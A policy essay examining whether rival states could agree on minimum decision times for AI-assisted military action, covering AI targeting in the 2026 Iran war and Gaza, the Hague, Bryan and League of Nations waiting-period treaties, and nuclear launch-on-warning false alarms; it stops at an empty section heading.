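# Could rival states agree on minimum decision times for AI-assisted military action?

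## What a minimum decision time would limit, and how AI shortens decisions

A minimum decision time is a rule requiring a set interval between a defined start, such as a warning or a machine's recommendation, and an order to use force. It would limit how fast states act without restricting their weapons or software, unlike most arms control, which limits what states own. Rival states have never agreed on one for AI-assisted military action, which here means any use of force in which software finds, ranks or recommends targets or responses, whether or not a person approves each one.

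The case for considering such a rule is that armed forces now use AI largely to save time. The biggest example so far is the US war with Iran, which began with joint US-Israeli strikes on 28 February 2026 and was still going on in late November. Eleven days in, Admiral Brad Cooper, who runs American operations in the Middle East as head of US Central Command, said that AI tools could "turn processes that used to take hours and sometimes even days into seconds" (DefenseScoop, *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran*). Speed is also official policy. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reported that the Pentagon's 2026 AI strategy calls for an "AI-first" force.

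### The parts of the rule

An agreement on a minimum decision time would have to specify which decisions it covers, what starts and stops the clock, how long the interval lasts, and what is exempt.

Negotiators would find it hard to define which strikes a minimum decision time covers, because AI is rarely used at only one stage of a strike. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, lists targeting tasks that AI tools help with, including merging intelligence, spotting and tracking objects, proposing courses of action, estimating collateral damage and assessing the result. A strike might use AI for all of these tasks or only the first. Negotiators would have to decide how much AI help brings a strike under the rule, or else cover every strike.

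Deciding when the clock starts and stops raises a similar difficulty. The main American targeting platform is Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, by Matt Mande and Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, describes how it works. A computer-vision model puts a yellow box around a possible target in live video, a person checks the label, and later a user may pick that target and see a ranked list of weapons to hit it with. The clock could start at any of those moments. If it starts at the yellow box, the minimum time will already have passed for a target that has sat in a database for a month, and an officer could order the strike seconds after opening the file. Starting the clock when the approving officer receives the recommendation would protect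 more time for thinking. The clock could stop when the strike is ordered or when the weapon is released, which can be long afterward.

A minimum decision time would need exemptions, because no navy would accept a wait before shooting at a missile that is about to hit its ship. Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, notes that the speed of such attacks already forces militaries to automate the close defence of ships, bases and vehicles. But states describe most of their uses of force as self-defence, so an exemption for self-defence could exclude most of the actions the rule is meant to limit. The exemption would have to be narrower, covering perhaps only fire against weapons already in flight.

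Other proposals for controlling military AI would limit what a state has. A weapons limit counts launchers or bans a type of drone, a computing limit caps the chips or computation used for a model, and a capability limit bans models that exceed an agreed level of ability. All of these are hard to apply because AI is a general-purpose technology, which Scharre compares to electricity rather than to a tank. The techniques used to find a missile battery can also be used to schedule truck repairs. Anisha Mohammed, an undergraduate writing in Oxford Political Review's *Governing Acceleration*, adds that a ban on autonomous weapons would not cover the systems now in use, because a person formally makes the decision in all of them. Mohammed suggests "structured delays" for high-risk decisions, along with compulsory human review and independent teams that challenge the machine's recommendations,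 but does not propose a length for the delay or a way to enforce it.

There is a price for regulating conduct. Satellites can photograph a missile silo, but nothing visible from outside distinguishes an officer who waits ten minutes from one who waits ten seconds. How much this matters depends on what creates the wait:

- A procedural delay exists because orders require it, for instance a standing order that a military lawyer must have an hour with each target file. A new order cancels it.
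- A technical delay comes from software or electronics, such as an approval button that stays locked until a timer runs out. Removing it takes an engineer and new code.
- A physical delay comes from the state of the hardware. If a country stores its warheads apart from its missiles, crews must fetch and fit them before anyone can launch, whatever the orders say.

Militaries can also remove procedural delays without deciding that restraint no longer matters. The US military has planned its daily air sorties on a 72-hour timeline for decades, and researchers at CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, see AI as an opportunity to revisit it. The timeline gives staff three days to notice a mistake, though nobody designed it as a safeguard.

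### Seconds, hours and days

How long the minimum could be depends on the decision. For a single strike, it could plausibly be as short as a few seconds, and one recent proposal would set it at five. That might prevent reflexive approval, but it would not leave time to check a second source. A government deciding on a nuclear response has minutes, or hours if it is prepared to wait until after the first explosions to respond. A state that starts a war usually has days or more to decide, because it chooses when to begin.

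Some decisions fall between these scales, and one of them led to an alarming AI incident in 2026. Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, described a false report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. It circulated in the US military that spring, during the Iran war. According to Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, an analyst at US Special Operations Command had produced the report with a large language model, and the military quickly prepared to intercept the ship by force. Mehta (2026), in *US Military Nearly Intercepted Chinese Ship After AI-Generated Intelligence Error*, noted that officials found the error shortly before the planned operation. The preparations happened to take long enough for someone to catch the mistake, and a minimum decision time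 would make such an interval a requirement.

### From sensor to strike

Soldiers call the path from sensor to strike the kill chain. Sensors collect data, and analysts merge it. Someone finds and identifies a possible target, and staff rank it against others. Planners match it to a weapon and estimate the harm to civilians. A commander approves the strike, and the weapon is fired. Afterwards, analysts assess the damage, and the cycle starts again.

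Maven saves time at most of the steps before approval. Merging data used to be the slowest step. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who was Project Maven's founding director, said in March 2026 that analysts once spent 97 per cent of their time assembling data and 3 per cent analysing it. By 2024 Central Command's version of Maven combined 179 data sources on one map, according to CSIS. Finding targets was also slow. An executive at the satellite company Maxar told CSIS in 2022 that a single analyst would need 85 years to review one day of the company's images. Vision models now review the images first. Once a user has picked a target, the software proposes aircraft or other units that could strike it and compares them by time, distance and fuel. Staff used to do this across eight or nine separate systems, moving detections between them by hand. Maven also speeds up the steps after a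 strike. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, writes that the system can go through damage reports and produce new target lists within minutes.

The remaining steps are the weapon's flight, which software barely affects, and the approval. AI does not shorten approval directly. On Cukor's figures it could even lengthen it, since people who no longer spend nearly the whole day collecting data have more time to think. Mande and Allen take roughly this view, and write that Maven can speed up targeting decisions without any loss of analytical rigour. Whether it does so in practice depends on whether commanders use the time they save for checking or for more targets.

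### What the tempo figures measure

In Gaza, according to people who did the work, the time AI saved was used to process more targets. *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) draws on investigations that the magazines +972 and Local Call published in 2023 and 2024. Sources told the journalists that AI had raised the Israeli military's output from 50 targets a year to 100 a day, an increase of about 700 times. One source, who reviewed people marked by a system called Lavender, spent about 20 seconds on each before authorising a bombing, just to make sure that the target was male. At that pace, one officer could review 100 names in 33 minutes. The investigations reported an error rate of about 10 per cent. These accounts are all anonymous, and Amoroso and colleagues write of Israel's "alleged" use of the systems, but the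 accounts are rare evidence of how long a reviewer spent on each target. Nothing comparable is public for Iran, where the RUSI researchers call the degree of human oversight unclear.

The public data on Iran are counts of targets. US forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 2,000 by 5 March, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). Klare reports that the White House counted more than 13,000 in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. That is consistent with a CSIS estimate of 300 to 500 a day once the campaign had settled down, reported by Al-Monitor (2026).

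AI's contribution to this pace is uncertain. Three people familiar with Maven told the Washington Post that it was supplying targets and priorities in real time (republished in The News International, 2026). Mande and Allen call the first day a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. But Cooper described the opening assault as nearly double the scale of the one on Iraq in 2003, when no such system existed. If he was counting targets, "tenfold" looks too high. Katrina Manson, a reporter whose book on Project Maven came out in 2026, told Hendrix (2026) in the interview *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* that the thousand targets "doesn't have to be because of AI". The saving in staff is better documented. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, an Army corps using Maven matched the performance of the 2003 Iraq targeting cell with about 20 people, compared with more than 2,000 in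 the original.

A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, but each decision can take longer than that because many teams work at once. The simplest minimum decision time would make every target wait for a set period, such as an hour. A force striking 1,000 targets a day would still strike about 1,000 a day, each an hour later, with about 42 in the queue at any moment, though it would lose some mobile targets that drove away in the meantime. People near the targets would be safer only if somebody spent the hour checking. Requiring a person to *work* on each target for an hour would be a much tighter limit, because it would take 1,000 hours of review a day, or 125 officers on eight-hour shifts.

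Direct measurements of time are scarcer. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who heads Air Force Special Operations Command, credited AI with cutting the time to get threat intelligence to a cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. Lieutenant Colonel Patricia Brennan cites his figure in The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (2026). His figure concerns warnings that protect aircrews, which hardly anyone would want to slow down. Anna Mysyshyn, an AI-governance researcher, told a congressional hearing in September that AI had shortened decisions in Ukraine from hours to minutes.

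### Why waiting is not the same as checking

Mysyshyn also told the hearing that an approval button does not by itself demonstrate control. The main reason is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking, even when warning signs or contrary information are available. Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, highlights an account from Manson's book in which an American officer who worked with Maven described approving its detections rapidly: "Accept. Accept. Accept." Incentives also discourage officers from overriding the system. Amoroso and colleagues point out that an officer who overrides it wrongly takes the blame personally, while one who follows a bad recommendation can blame the software. In the Gaza accounts, superiors also judged reviewers by how many targets they generated.

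A minimum decision time would not by itself correct outdated intelligence. On the first day of the Iran war, a US cruise missile strike hit a girls' school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. According to Klare, Central Command's preliminary assessment was that American intelligence maps did not show that the building, once part of a military base, had long since become a school. Klare calls AI's part in the strike unclear, and officials told the New York Times that human error was the more likely cause. An extra hour would have helped only if someone had used it to look at newer images. A minimum decision time therefore needs to come with a required check, such as a second source or a second reviewer.

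Amoroso and colleagues distinguish between *induced* and *inherent* shortages of time, which helps to show where a minimum decision time could work. In Gaza the shortage was induced, because commanders set the pace and could have set a different one. In nuclear warning the shortage is inherent, because missiles are on their way. An agreement can remove only induced shortages.

### Weapon speed and the flash war

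AI has changed how quickly a state gets from data to an order (decision speed) much more than how quickly a weapon arrives (weapon speed). Amoroso and colleagues note that a nuclear missile typically takes a little under 30 minutes from launch to impact. If software identified the launch in one second, leaders could use nearly all of that time to wait and to check. They doubt that the gain would be so large in practice. Even a very accurate system will occasionally report an attack that is not happening, and acting on that report could start a nuclear war, so people must verify each alarm. Verification takes longer when nobody can see how the software reached its answer, and it may use up all the time the software saved.

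How long a state can wait depends on how soon the target could move or an incoming weapon could hit. A headquarters building will still be there tomorrow, but a mobile launcher may be gone in minutes, and a ship's crew may have only seconds before an incoming missile hits.

Weapon speed also bears on the fear of a "flash war", in which automated systems on two sides react to each other and escalate before people can intervene. The name echoes the "flash crash" of 2010, when share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes amid automated trading. Scharre describes how rivals could each automate a little more to avoid being slower, until the fighting moves too fast for the people in charge to control. Some Chinese scholars call the result a battlefield "singularity", and some American scholars call it "hyperwar". Financial regulators responded to flash crashes by imposing automatic trading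 halts, but Scharre stresses that states have no regulator above them who could do the same.

There are good reasons to doubt that such a spiral could happen across a whole war. Computerised trades take effect immediately, but ships and aircraft take minutes or days to arrive, and a commander can call most of them back. A spiral also requires both sides to have systems that can use force without approval, and in Scharre's account militaries had so far confined these systems to narrow tasks such as close defence against rockets and missiles. Manson told Hendrix in April 2026 that a war in which both sides use AI faster than humans can think was not yet happening. A spiral is more realistic in cyber operations, where an attack arrives as fast as its code, and in short-range combat, where drones or ships are so close that weapons land within seconds.

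Those are also the places where states would find a compulsory wait hardest to accept, so the risk of a flash war is a weaker argument for a minimum decision time than it first appears. The risk that people will approve an action too hastily is a stronger argument. The incident with the Chinese ship was nearly an example, because a chain of officers believed a false report and any of them could have paused the operation.

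Speed may achieve less than its advocates expect. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that by July Cooper was telling Washington that the list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted, yet Iran was still striking US forces in late November. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory. But a government in a crisis may still think it needs to act fast, especially if it suspects that its rival has stopped observing the agreed wait. Have rivals ever kept to such a wait under that kind of pressure, and if so, what made them keep to it? Diplomats were writing waiting periods into treaties as early as 1907.

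## Treaties that made states wait before going to war, 1907–1939

In 1907, the Dutch delegation to the Second Hague Peace Conference wanted Hague Convention III, a treaty on how wars may begin, to require a 24-hour wait between a declaration of war and the first attack. The proposal failed by 16 votes to 13. Two later schemes did include a wait. William Jennings Bryan, the US Secretary of State, negotiated the first in 1913 and 1914, and the second was part of the Covenant of the League of Nations, the League's founding treaty of 1919. All three dealt with the decision to start a war, where a wait is easiest to fit in, so waiting rules should have worked there if they work anywhere.

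### The 24 hours that the Hague conference rejected

In February 1904 Japanese torpedo boats attacked Russian warships at Port Arthur before Japan had declared war. Russia called it treachery, but attacking without a declaration was common. Frederick Maurice, a British general, had studied the wars of 1700 to 1872 and found fewer than ten in which a declaration came first. Russia put the opening of hostilities on the agenda for the 1907 Hague Peace Conference.

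In 1906 the Institute of International Law, a body of legal scholars, had adopted three rules: a state must give notice before fighting, the notice may be a declaration or an ultimatum, and the state must then wait long enough that nobody could call the notice a sham. The French delegation based its draft on the first two rules and left out the waiting period. The conference adopted the French wording, which in the U.S. State Department translation forbids hostilities "without previous and explicit warning". The warning must be a declaration of war with reasons or an ultimatum that threatens war. The rule applies only between states that have joined the convention.

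General den Beer Poortugael of the Netherlands tried to restore the missing rule with an amendment that would have barred hostilities until 24 hours after the other government received the declaration. He argued that without a fixed period, states might cut the warning to half an hour or less, making it an empty formality. He pointed out that armies ending an armistice already gave a fixed period of notice. Colonel Michelson of Russia supported him, saying that a guaranteed day would let states keep fewer troops ready for instant war and would give neutral governments a chance to mediate. Michelson thought 24 hours was too short but hoped that a later conference would lengthen it.

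France, Germany and Japan opposed the amendment without giving reasons. Of the eight great powers, six voted against it, Austria-Hungary abstained, and only Russia voted in favour. The amendment would have passed if two delegations had changed sides, but a wait that most great powers opposed would have had little effect, since each state could decline to ratify it.

The British Foreign Office's 1910 *Memorandum Setting Forth the International Law*, on merchant ships in wartime, described the Dutch proposal as an undue restriction on states at war. It then explained how Britain could take advantage of the lack of a required waiting period. Britain could hand a declaration of war to the enemy's embassy in London at 8 a.m., allow an hour for the news to travel, and seize every enemy merchant ship in British ports at 9 a.m. The memorandum advised against an ultimatum, because a stated deadline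 would give the faster ships time to escape.

A day also mattered more at sea than on land because governments generally knew where foreign armies were but often had to guess where fleets were, and a fleet could move a long way in 24 hours. The conference also rejected a Belgian proposal to give neutral countries 48 hours before their duties began. Opponents said neutrals might use the time to sell warships to one side.

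Some people thought the convention would reduce the fear of surprise attack even though it set no waiting period. The Spectator (1907) welcomed it, arguing that states that fear attack are likely to attack first. By December 1914, 28 states had joined, including every great power except Italy, which had signed but not ratified (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, *The Hague Convention (III) of 1907 Relative to the Opening of Hostilities*).

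The convention left each government to choose its own interval. In the summer of 1914 Austria-Hungary gave Serbia 48 hours to answer its ultimatum, and Germany gave Belgium 12. In 1941 Japan planned an interval close to Poortugael's half-hour, intending to deliver its final note in Washington about 30 minutes before attacking Pearl Harbor. Because of delays at the embassy, the note arrived after the attack had begun.

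### The Bryan treaties

Bryan's treaties came much closer to imposing a real wait. Each was between the United States and one other country. In a letter printed in his newspaper, The Commoner, Bryan compared the first twenty and identified the August 1913 treaty with Salvador as the earliest. About thirty countries eventually signed one, though some of the treaties never took effect.

*Advancement of the Cause of General Peace with Nicaragua* (Wilson, 1914) contains a typical treaty of this kind, which Wilson sent to the Senate. The United States and Nicaragua agreed to submit "all disputes between them, of every nature whatsoever" to a commission if diplomacy failed, and not to declare war or begin hostilities until the commission had investigated and reported. Each government would choose one commissioner from its own country and one from a third country, and the two governments would choose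 the fifth together. The commission could offer to investigate without being invited, which spared an angry government the embarrassment of asking.

These treaties gave the commission a year to report, counted from when it declared its investigation open. The ban on fighting ended with the report, so a commission that reported after a month would have ended the wait then, unless the treaty said otherwise. The two governments could agree to extend the year, and the British treaty, in the text published by the FCDO (1914), Britain's foreign ministry, also allowed them to shorten it. The Nicaraguan treaty required the parties to refer a dispute they had failed to settle "at once", but its promise not to fight covered only the period of the investigation and report. A government acting in bad faith could therefore have argued that it was free to attack before the commission began work.

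The treaties under Bryan's plan covered every kind of dispute because they left each side free to do as it liked once it had the report. Earlier American arbitration treaties had excluded questions of vital interest, independence and national honour, which are the ones most likely to cause a war, because governments would not let outsiders decide them.

Bryan also saw that a state might spend the year arming. The Nicaraguan treaty barred both countries from expanding their military or naval programmes during the investigation. Either country could resume building if a third country threatened it, but it first had to tell the other in confidence, and the other could then do the same. Under one of the treaties in the U.S. State Department collection, the commission had to recommend temporary measures to protect each side's rights before it reported.

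Nobody ever tested these promises in a crisis that might have led to war. The only commission known to have decided a case met in the early 1990s, under the US treaty with Chile. It set the compensation Chile would pay for the 1976 car bombing in Washington that killed Orlando Letelier, a former Chilean minister, and his colleague Ronni Moffitt. Britain and France signed their treaties in September 1914, when they were already fighting Germany, and those treaties covered only disputes with the United States. No two European rivals had agreed to wait a year before going to war with each other.

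### Why Germany stayed out

Germany approved of Bryan's idea in principle but never signed a treaty. James Gerard, then the US ambassador in Berlin, explained why in his memoir *My Four Years in Germany* (1917). Gottlieb von Jagow, the German foreign minister, told him that Germany did not mind signing with the United States, but that Britain, France and Russia would then ask for similar treaties. Refusing them would look almost like a declaration of war, Jagow said, and accepting would take away Germany's greatest military asset, its readiness for a sudden attack.

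Gerard published this after the United States had entered the war against Germany, so he had a motive to make the German government look aggressive. But his account agrees with the *Autobiography of Andrew Dickson White*, which was published nine years before the war began. White led the American delegation at the first Hague conference, and he recalled that in June 1899 Count Münster, the head of the German delegation, told him arbitration would harm Germany. Münster said that Germany could mobilise its army in ten days, that neither France nor Russia could match this, and that arbitration would simply give them time to get ready.

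At the conference itself, the German delegates gave a milder reason. Professor Zorn said that the world had too little experience of arbitration for his government to agree to make it compulsory. The text on mediation suggests that speed also concerned other delegates. Under the 1899 convention, a state that accepts mediation may keep mobilising unless it agrees to stop. Count Nigra of Italy, who proposed this clause, explained that some large powers, which he did not name, were ready for immediate war and would reject mediation without it.

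By 1907 Germany had accepted outside judgment on some disputes, signing arbitration treaties with Britain and the United States that covered legal questions and the meaning of treaties. Those disputes were unlikely to lead to war, so a delay in settling them did not weaken the German army. But if it had been made to wait a year before a major war, the army would have lost the lead that Münster described.

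### The League's three months

The drafters of the League Covenant had in mind the July crisis of 1914, in which Britain declared war 12 days after Austria's ultimatum to Serbia. Article 12 required members to take any dispute "likely to lead to a rupture" to arbitration, to the League Council or, from 1924, to a court. Members promised not to go to war until three months after the arbitrators' award, the court's decision or the Council's report.

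Bryan's treaties barred war until the report was issued. The Covenant barred it for three more months, which gave governments and the public time to read the report. The Council had six months to report, so taking a dispute to it could delay war by up to nine months. Arbitrators only had to decide within "a reasonable time".

The Covenant bound every member of the League, including rivals, although the United States never joined. Unlike the Hague convention and the Bryan treaties, it also included a penalty. Under Article 16, a member that broke its promise by going to war was treated as having attacked all the others, and they had to cut off trade with it.

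The largest gap was that the treaties did not define "war". In 1907 the Chinese delegate asked how the Hague convention would distinguish a war from a "military expedition", and nobody seems to have answered him. Italy used the same ambiguity in 1923. It bombarded and occupied the Greek island of Corfu after gunmen killed an Italian general in Greece, and said that this was not an act of war. The jurists the League consulted afterwards would not say that such force always broke the Covenant. The Covenant also allowed a state to go to war after the full waiting period in some cases, such as when the Council failed to agree on a report.

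### Italy and Ethiopia

The hardest test of Article 12 began on 5 December 1934 at Walwal, a group of wells in a disputed border region between Ethiopia and Italian Somaliland. Ethiopian soldiers escorting a British and Ethiopian boundary commission fought an Italian colonial garrison there, and well over 100 people died. Ethiopia and Italy both belonged to the League. Ethiopia asked for arbitration under their 1928 treaty, but Italy demanded an apology and compensation.

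In January 1935 the League Council left Italy and Ethiopia to settle the Walwal clash under their 1928 treaty. On 17 March Ethiopia asked the Council to examine the whole dispute. The two governments argued for months about the arbitrators, and in May the Council gave them until 25 August to finish. The arbitrators ruled on 3 September that neither side was to blame for Walwal. The Council was still preparing its own report when Italy invaded Ethiopia on 3 October, without declaring war.

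Italy invaded too early on any reading of Article 12. It had to wait until 3 December if the waiting period ran from the award, or until January 1936 if it ran from the Council's report of 7 October. The Council had also missed its own deadline, which fell in mid-September, six months after Ethiopia's appeal.

Italy used these months to prepare for war. On 30 December 1934, less than four weeks after Walwal, Benito Mussolini secretly ordered his commanders to prepare for the total conquest of Ethiopia, starting in October 1935. In March he wrote to General Emilio De Bono, his commander in East Africa, that he wanted a force of 300,000 there by the autumn. De Bono had asked for three divisions, and Mussolini promised ten. De Bono later published the letter in his memoirs.

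The wait did not cool the dispute, but it is less clear that it helped Italy prepare. Mussolini needed most of 1935 to ship an army through the Suez Canal, build up ports and roads in Eritrea, and wait for the summer rains to end. He would probably have attacked at about the same time if the League had done nothing. The procedure barely constrained him while he was preparing, and he ignored it once he was ready. The Walwal dispute was also a poor candidate for a cooling-off period, because Mussolini had been planning a war before the clash and used it as a pretext.

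Ethiopia gained less from the months of delay. It had almost no arms industry, and in the summer of 1935 Britain and France stopped selling weapons to both sides. This hardly affected Italy, which made its own. Emperor Haile Selassie also pulled his troops back 30 kilometres from the Eritrean border so that Italy could not claim another provocation. The Covenant had no equivalent of Bryan's freeze on military programmes, and the wait left Ethiopia weaker relative to Italy than it had been at the start.

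Only four days after the invasion, the League Council found that Italy had gone to war in disregard of Article 12. About fifty states agreed to impose sanctions, which began on 18 November. The sanctions did not cover oil, and Britain kept the Suez Canal open to Italian troopships. Italian forces took Addis Ababa in May 1936, and the League lifted the sanctions in July.

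## Launch on warning and the attempts to lengthen nuclear decisions

The treaties of 1913 to 1919 called for states to wait for months, but a nuclear missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States. The United States has long kept missiles ready for launch on warning, which means launching nuclear weapons after sensors report an attack but before any warhead has landed. It is meant to protect missiles in fixed silos, which an attacker can locate in advance and destroy on the ground. As a result, the US president, who alone can order a nuclear launch, may have only two or three minutes to decide.

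### Thirty minutes from launch to impact

The timeline below is for a Russian attack on American missile silos and starts when the first Russian missile launches. Its figures come from different decades, so the boundaries between the steps are approximate.

- Minutes 0 to 5, detection. Infrared satellites pick up the heat of the missiles' engines. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) gives 25 to 30 minutes as the warning time from the satellites that the United States was preparing to deploy at the end of the 1960s, so a report should arrive within about five minutes of launch.
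- Minutes 5 to 15, assessment. Analysts ask whether the report makes sense in the international situation. A second kind of sensor must also confirm the attack before officers treat it as real, as Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019), in *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, explain. In practice that means radar, which cannot see a missile until it climbs above the horizon. The radars of the early 1960s gave about 15 minutes of warning.
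- Minutes 15 to 20, conference. Officers at several command centres confer, and they call the president if they still believe the report. According to the Congressional Research Service (2024), the defence secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff join the call, and the head of US Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, explains the options.
- Minutes 20 to 23, decision. Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, gives the president two or three minutes at best. Robert Gates, a former CIA director, wrote of three to seven minutes in the Carter years.
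- Minutes 23 to 30, order and launch. A RAND report from 1975, which the National Security Archive (2019) published, estimated that Minuteman missiles would reach high altitude about seven minutes after the president's decision. The crew's share of this is under five minutes, according to the National Park Service, which now runs a Minuteman site as a museum. Two officers had to turn keys 12 feet apart at the same moment, and another launch centre or an aircraft had to send a second "vote". Nobody can call the missiles back.

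If radar confirms the attack at minute 15 and the president must decide by minute 23, the conference, the briefing and the decision have to fit into eight minutes. An attacker could leave less time by firing from submarines near the coast. In the late 1960s, American radars gave only three to seven minutes of warning of such an attack, and launching the Minuteman missiles would have taken all of that time.

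In 2018, Congress asked for ways to give the president more time to decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. In the resulting study, Chambers and colleagues at the Institute for Defense Analyses point out that a president can always wait, and that successive administrations have had a policy of not relying on launch on warning. They think the pressure to launch would be high only if a massive attack looked likely to destroy American forces, which they consider extremely unlikely. According to a critique from the Carter administration, a president could decide in a few minutes, but policy should never make that necessary.

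### What people did with the minutes they had

On 9 November 1979, screens at American command centres showed a massive Soviet attack. Software that simulated such an attack for tests had somehow entered the live warning display. Senior officers held a conference, missile crews received a preliminary warning, and at least ten fighters took off. The aircraft from which the president would command a nuclear war also took off, without him aboard. Within minutes the officers checked the raw satellite and radar data, found no sign of an attack, and cancelled the alert. Forden's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* estimates that this and the other three best-known alarms each probably lasted less than ten minutes.

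The alarm of 3 June 1980 lasted much longer than that. Pavel Podvig, who studies Russia's nuclear forces, reconstructed it from declassified documents in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023). At 2:25 a.m. a display at Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, showed two missiles launched from submarines. Eighteen seconds later it showed 200. At 2:27 the duty officer sent bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. A minute later NORAD, which collected data from all the warning sensors, reported that none had detected anything.

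False numbers kept appearing, and at 2:39 the duty officer at the Pentagon convened a conference. NORAD judged the data false at 2:40. The officer nevertheless raised the conference to a higher level at 2:49, and two minutes later a command aircraft took off in the Pacific. The conference ended at 2:57, 32 minutes after the first reading, by which time real missiles would have landed. A chip worth less than 50 cents had caused the false numbers by putting 2s where a routine message should have had zeros. The fault returned on 6 June, while NORAD was trying to reproduce it, and Strategic Air Command sent its crews to their aircraft again. The command ended its alert 13 minutes after the conference closed.

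These officers had enough time. They could see data from some of the satellites and radars directly, and it showed no attack, but they still gave weight to the numbers on the faulty display and worked through their checklists. Podvig suggests that a checklist option for not trusting the display might have helped.

One of these alarms also reached the White House. Gates recounts in his memoirs that Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, got a call at three in the morning from his military assistant, William Odom, who told him that about 250 Soviet missiles were on their way. Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to strike back, but he decided to wait for confirmation before calling the president. In a second call, Odom raised the number to 2,200. A minute before Brzezinski meant to call Carter, Odom called again to say that other warning systems showed nothing.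 The National Security Archive's 2012 account places this in November 1979, while Kimball (2019) places it on 3 June 1980. The June date fits the 3 a.m. call better, because on Forden's account the 1979 alarm began shortly before 9 a.m.

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite warning system that had been working for about a year reported several launches from American missile fields because sunlight had reflected off high clouds at an unusual angle. Soviet radar could not have checked the report until any missiles rose above the horizon. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer in charge, judged the alarm false partly because he thought nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles. Forden notes that the result might have been different if the glint had looked like hundreds of launches.

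In January 1995 Russian radar crews saw a large research rocket climbing from Norway on a path like that of a missile launched from an American submarine. Such a missile could have exploded high in the atmosphere and blinded their radars to open a larger attack. Norway had announced the launch, but the notice never reached the crews. President Boris Yeltsin said afterwards that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. Russia Matters' *This Week in History* (2020) collects conflicting accounts of how serious the episode was. A former CIA official called it the most dangerous moment of the missile age. Podvig told the site that the alarm probably never reached Yeltsin that day, that officials may have staged the briefcase scene the next day, and that Russia's standard procedure is to wait for nuclear explosions on its own territory. Forden adds that Russian satellites were watching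 the American missile fields and would have shown no launches there.

People ended all four alarms by checking a second source or by asking whether the reported attack made sense, which took half an hour on 3 June 1980. Both methods would work less well in a crisis, when a leader who already expects an attack has less reason to doubt a report of one and would benefit more from extra time. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, argues that the American alarms could have gone worse if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests or with serious tension.

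### How much time each remedy adds

Better sensors would add the least time. Chambers and colleagues calculate that even perfect detection would gain only seconds or minutes, because the missile's flight time sets the limit. They would rather improve how people use the time available, for instance by having the president's advisers rehearse. Most of the officials who would join the call have had little contact with nuclear procedures.

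Changing launch orders could add hours or days to the decision. If a president orders that nobody may launch until a warhead has exploded, the decision to retaliate no longer has to be made during the missile's flight. It can wait as long as enough weapons and the means to command them survive. Such an order comes close to a minimum decision time because it sets the earliest moment at which retaliation can begin. A paper from the Carnegie Endowment (2015) proposed that the American and Russian presidents jointly give up launch on warning and stop rehearsing it. The paper acknowledged that neither side could verify the decision. Stopping the exercises would provide some visible evidence, but the delay would still be procedural, and a president could cancel it with a new order.

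Hardware changes are harder to undo. De-alerting means changing nuclear forces so that they take longer to launch, and Chambers and colleagues expect the more substantial proposals to delay a launch by many hours or days. A state could store warheads apart from its missiles, or remove a part that a missile needs. Vladimir Dvorkin, a retired Russian general, proposed removing the on-board batteries. According to Arms Control Wonk's *Dangers of Accidental Missile Launch* (2005), Podvig cited this as a technical step that could back up a political promise, even though nobody could verify it.

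Podvig regarded the lack of verification as an advantage, arguing in *Reducing the risk of accidental launch* (2005) that verification keeps de-alerting from being effective. One reason to think so is that a rival able to confirm that missiles are out of action can also see when it has an advantage and when it is about to lose that advantage. *Reducing the risk of an accidental launch* (2006), an article in Science & Global Security, concluded that verifiable de-alerting was more likely to raise the chance of an accidental launch than to lower it. It also found little benefit in merely cutting the number of warheads on high alert to about 500 on each side, since Russian forces would remain almost as vulnerable to a first strike.

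One reduction in readiness has lasted without a treaty. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush took American bombers off alert, and the Soviet Union answered with reductions. The bombers were still off alert when Chambers and colleagues wrote in 2019. Bombers are the easiest weapons to take off alert, because they can escape an attack by taking off and their crews can turn back. The United States therefore lost little by doing so, and it kept its silo missiles ready.

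The most famous agreement in this area did not give leaders more time to decide. In January 1994 Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin promised that their countries would stop aiming strategic missiles at each other by the end of May. American missiles now point at the open ocean by default, so one launched by accident would fall into the sea. But crews can quickly load real targets again, which is partly why Chambers and colleagues support the practice. Neither side could check the promise, because a missile's target is a setting in its computer that satellites cannot see, and an inspector who read the setting could vouch for it only until the next change. The United States and China made a similar promise in 1998. Detargeting protects against a narrow kind of accident, and governments could agree to it easily because they could still fight just as fast as before.

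### The race to restore readiness

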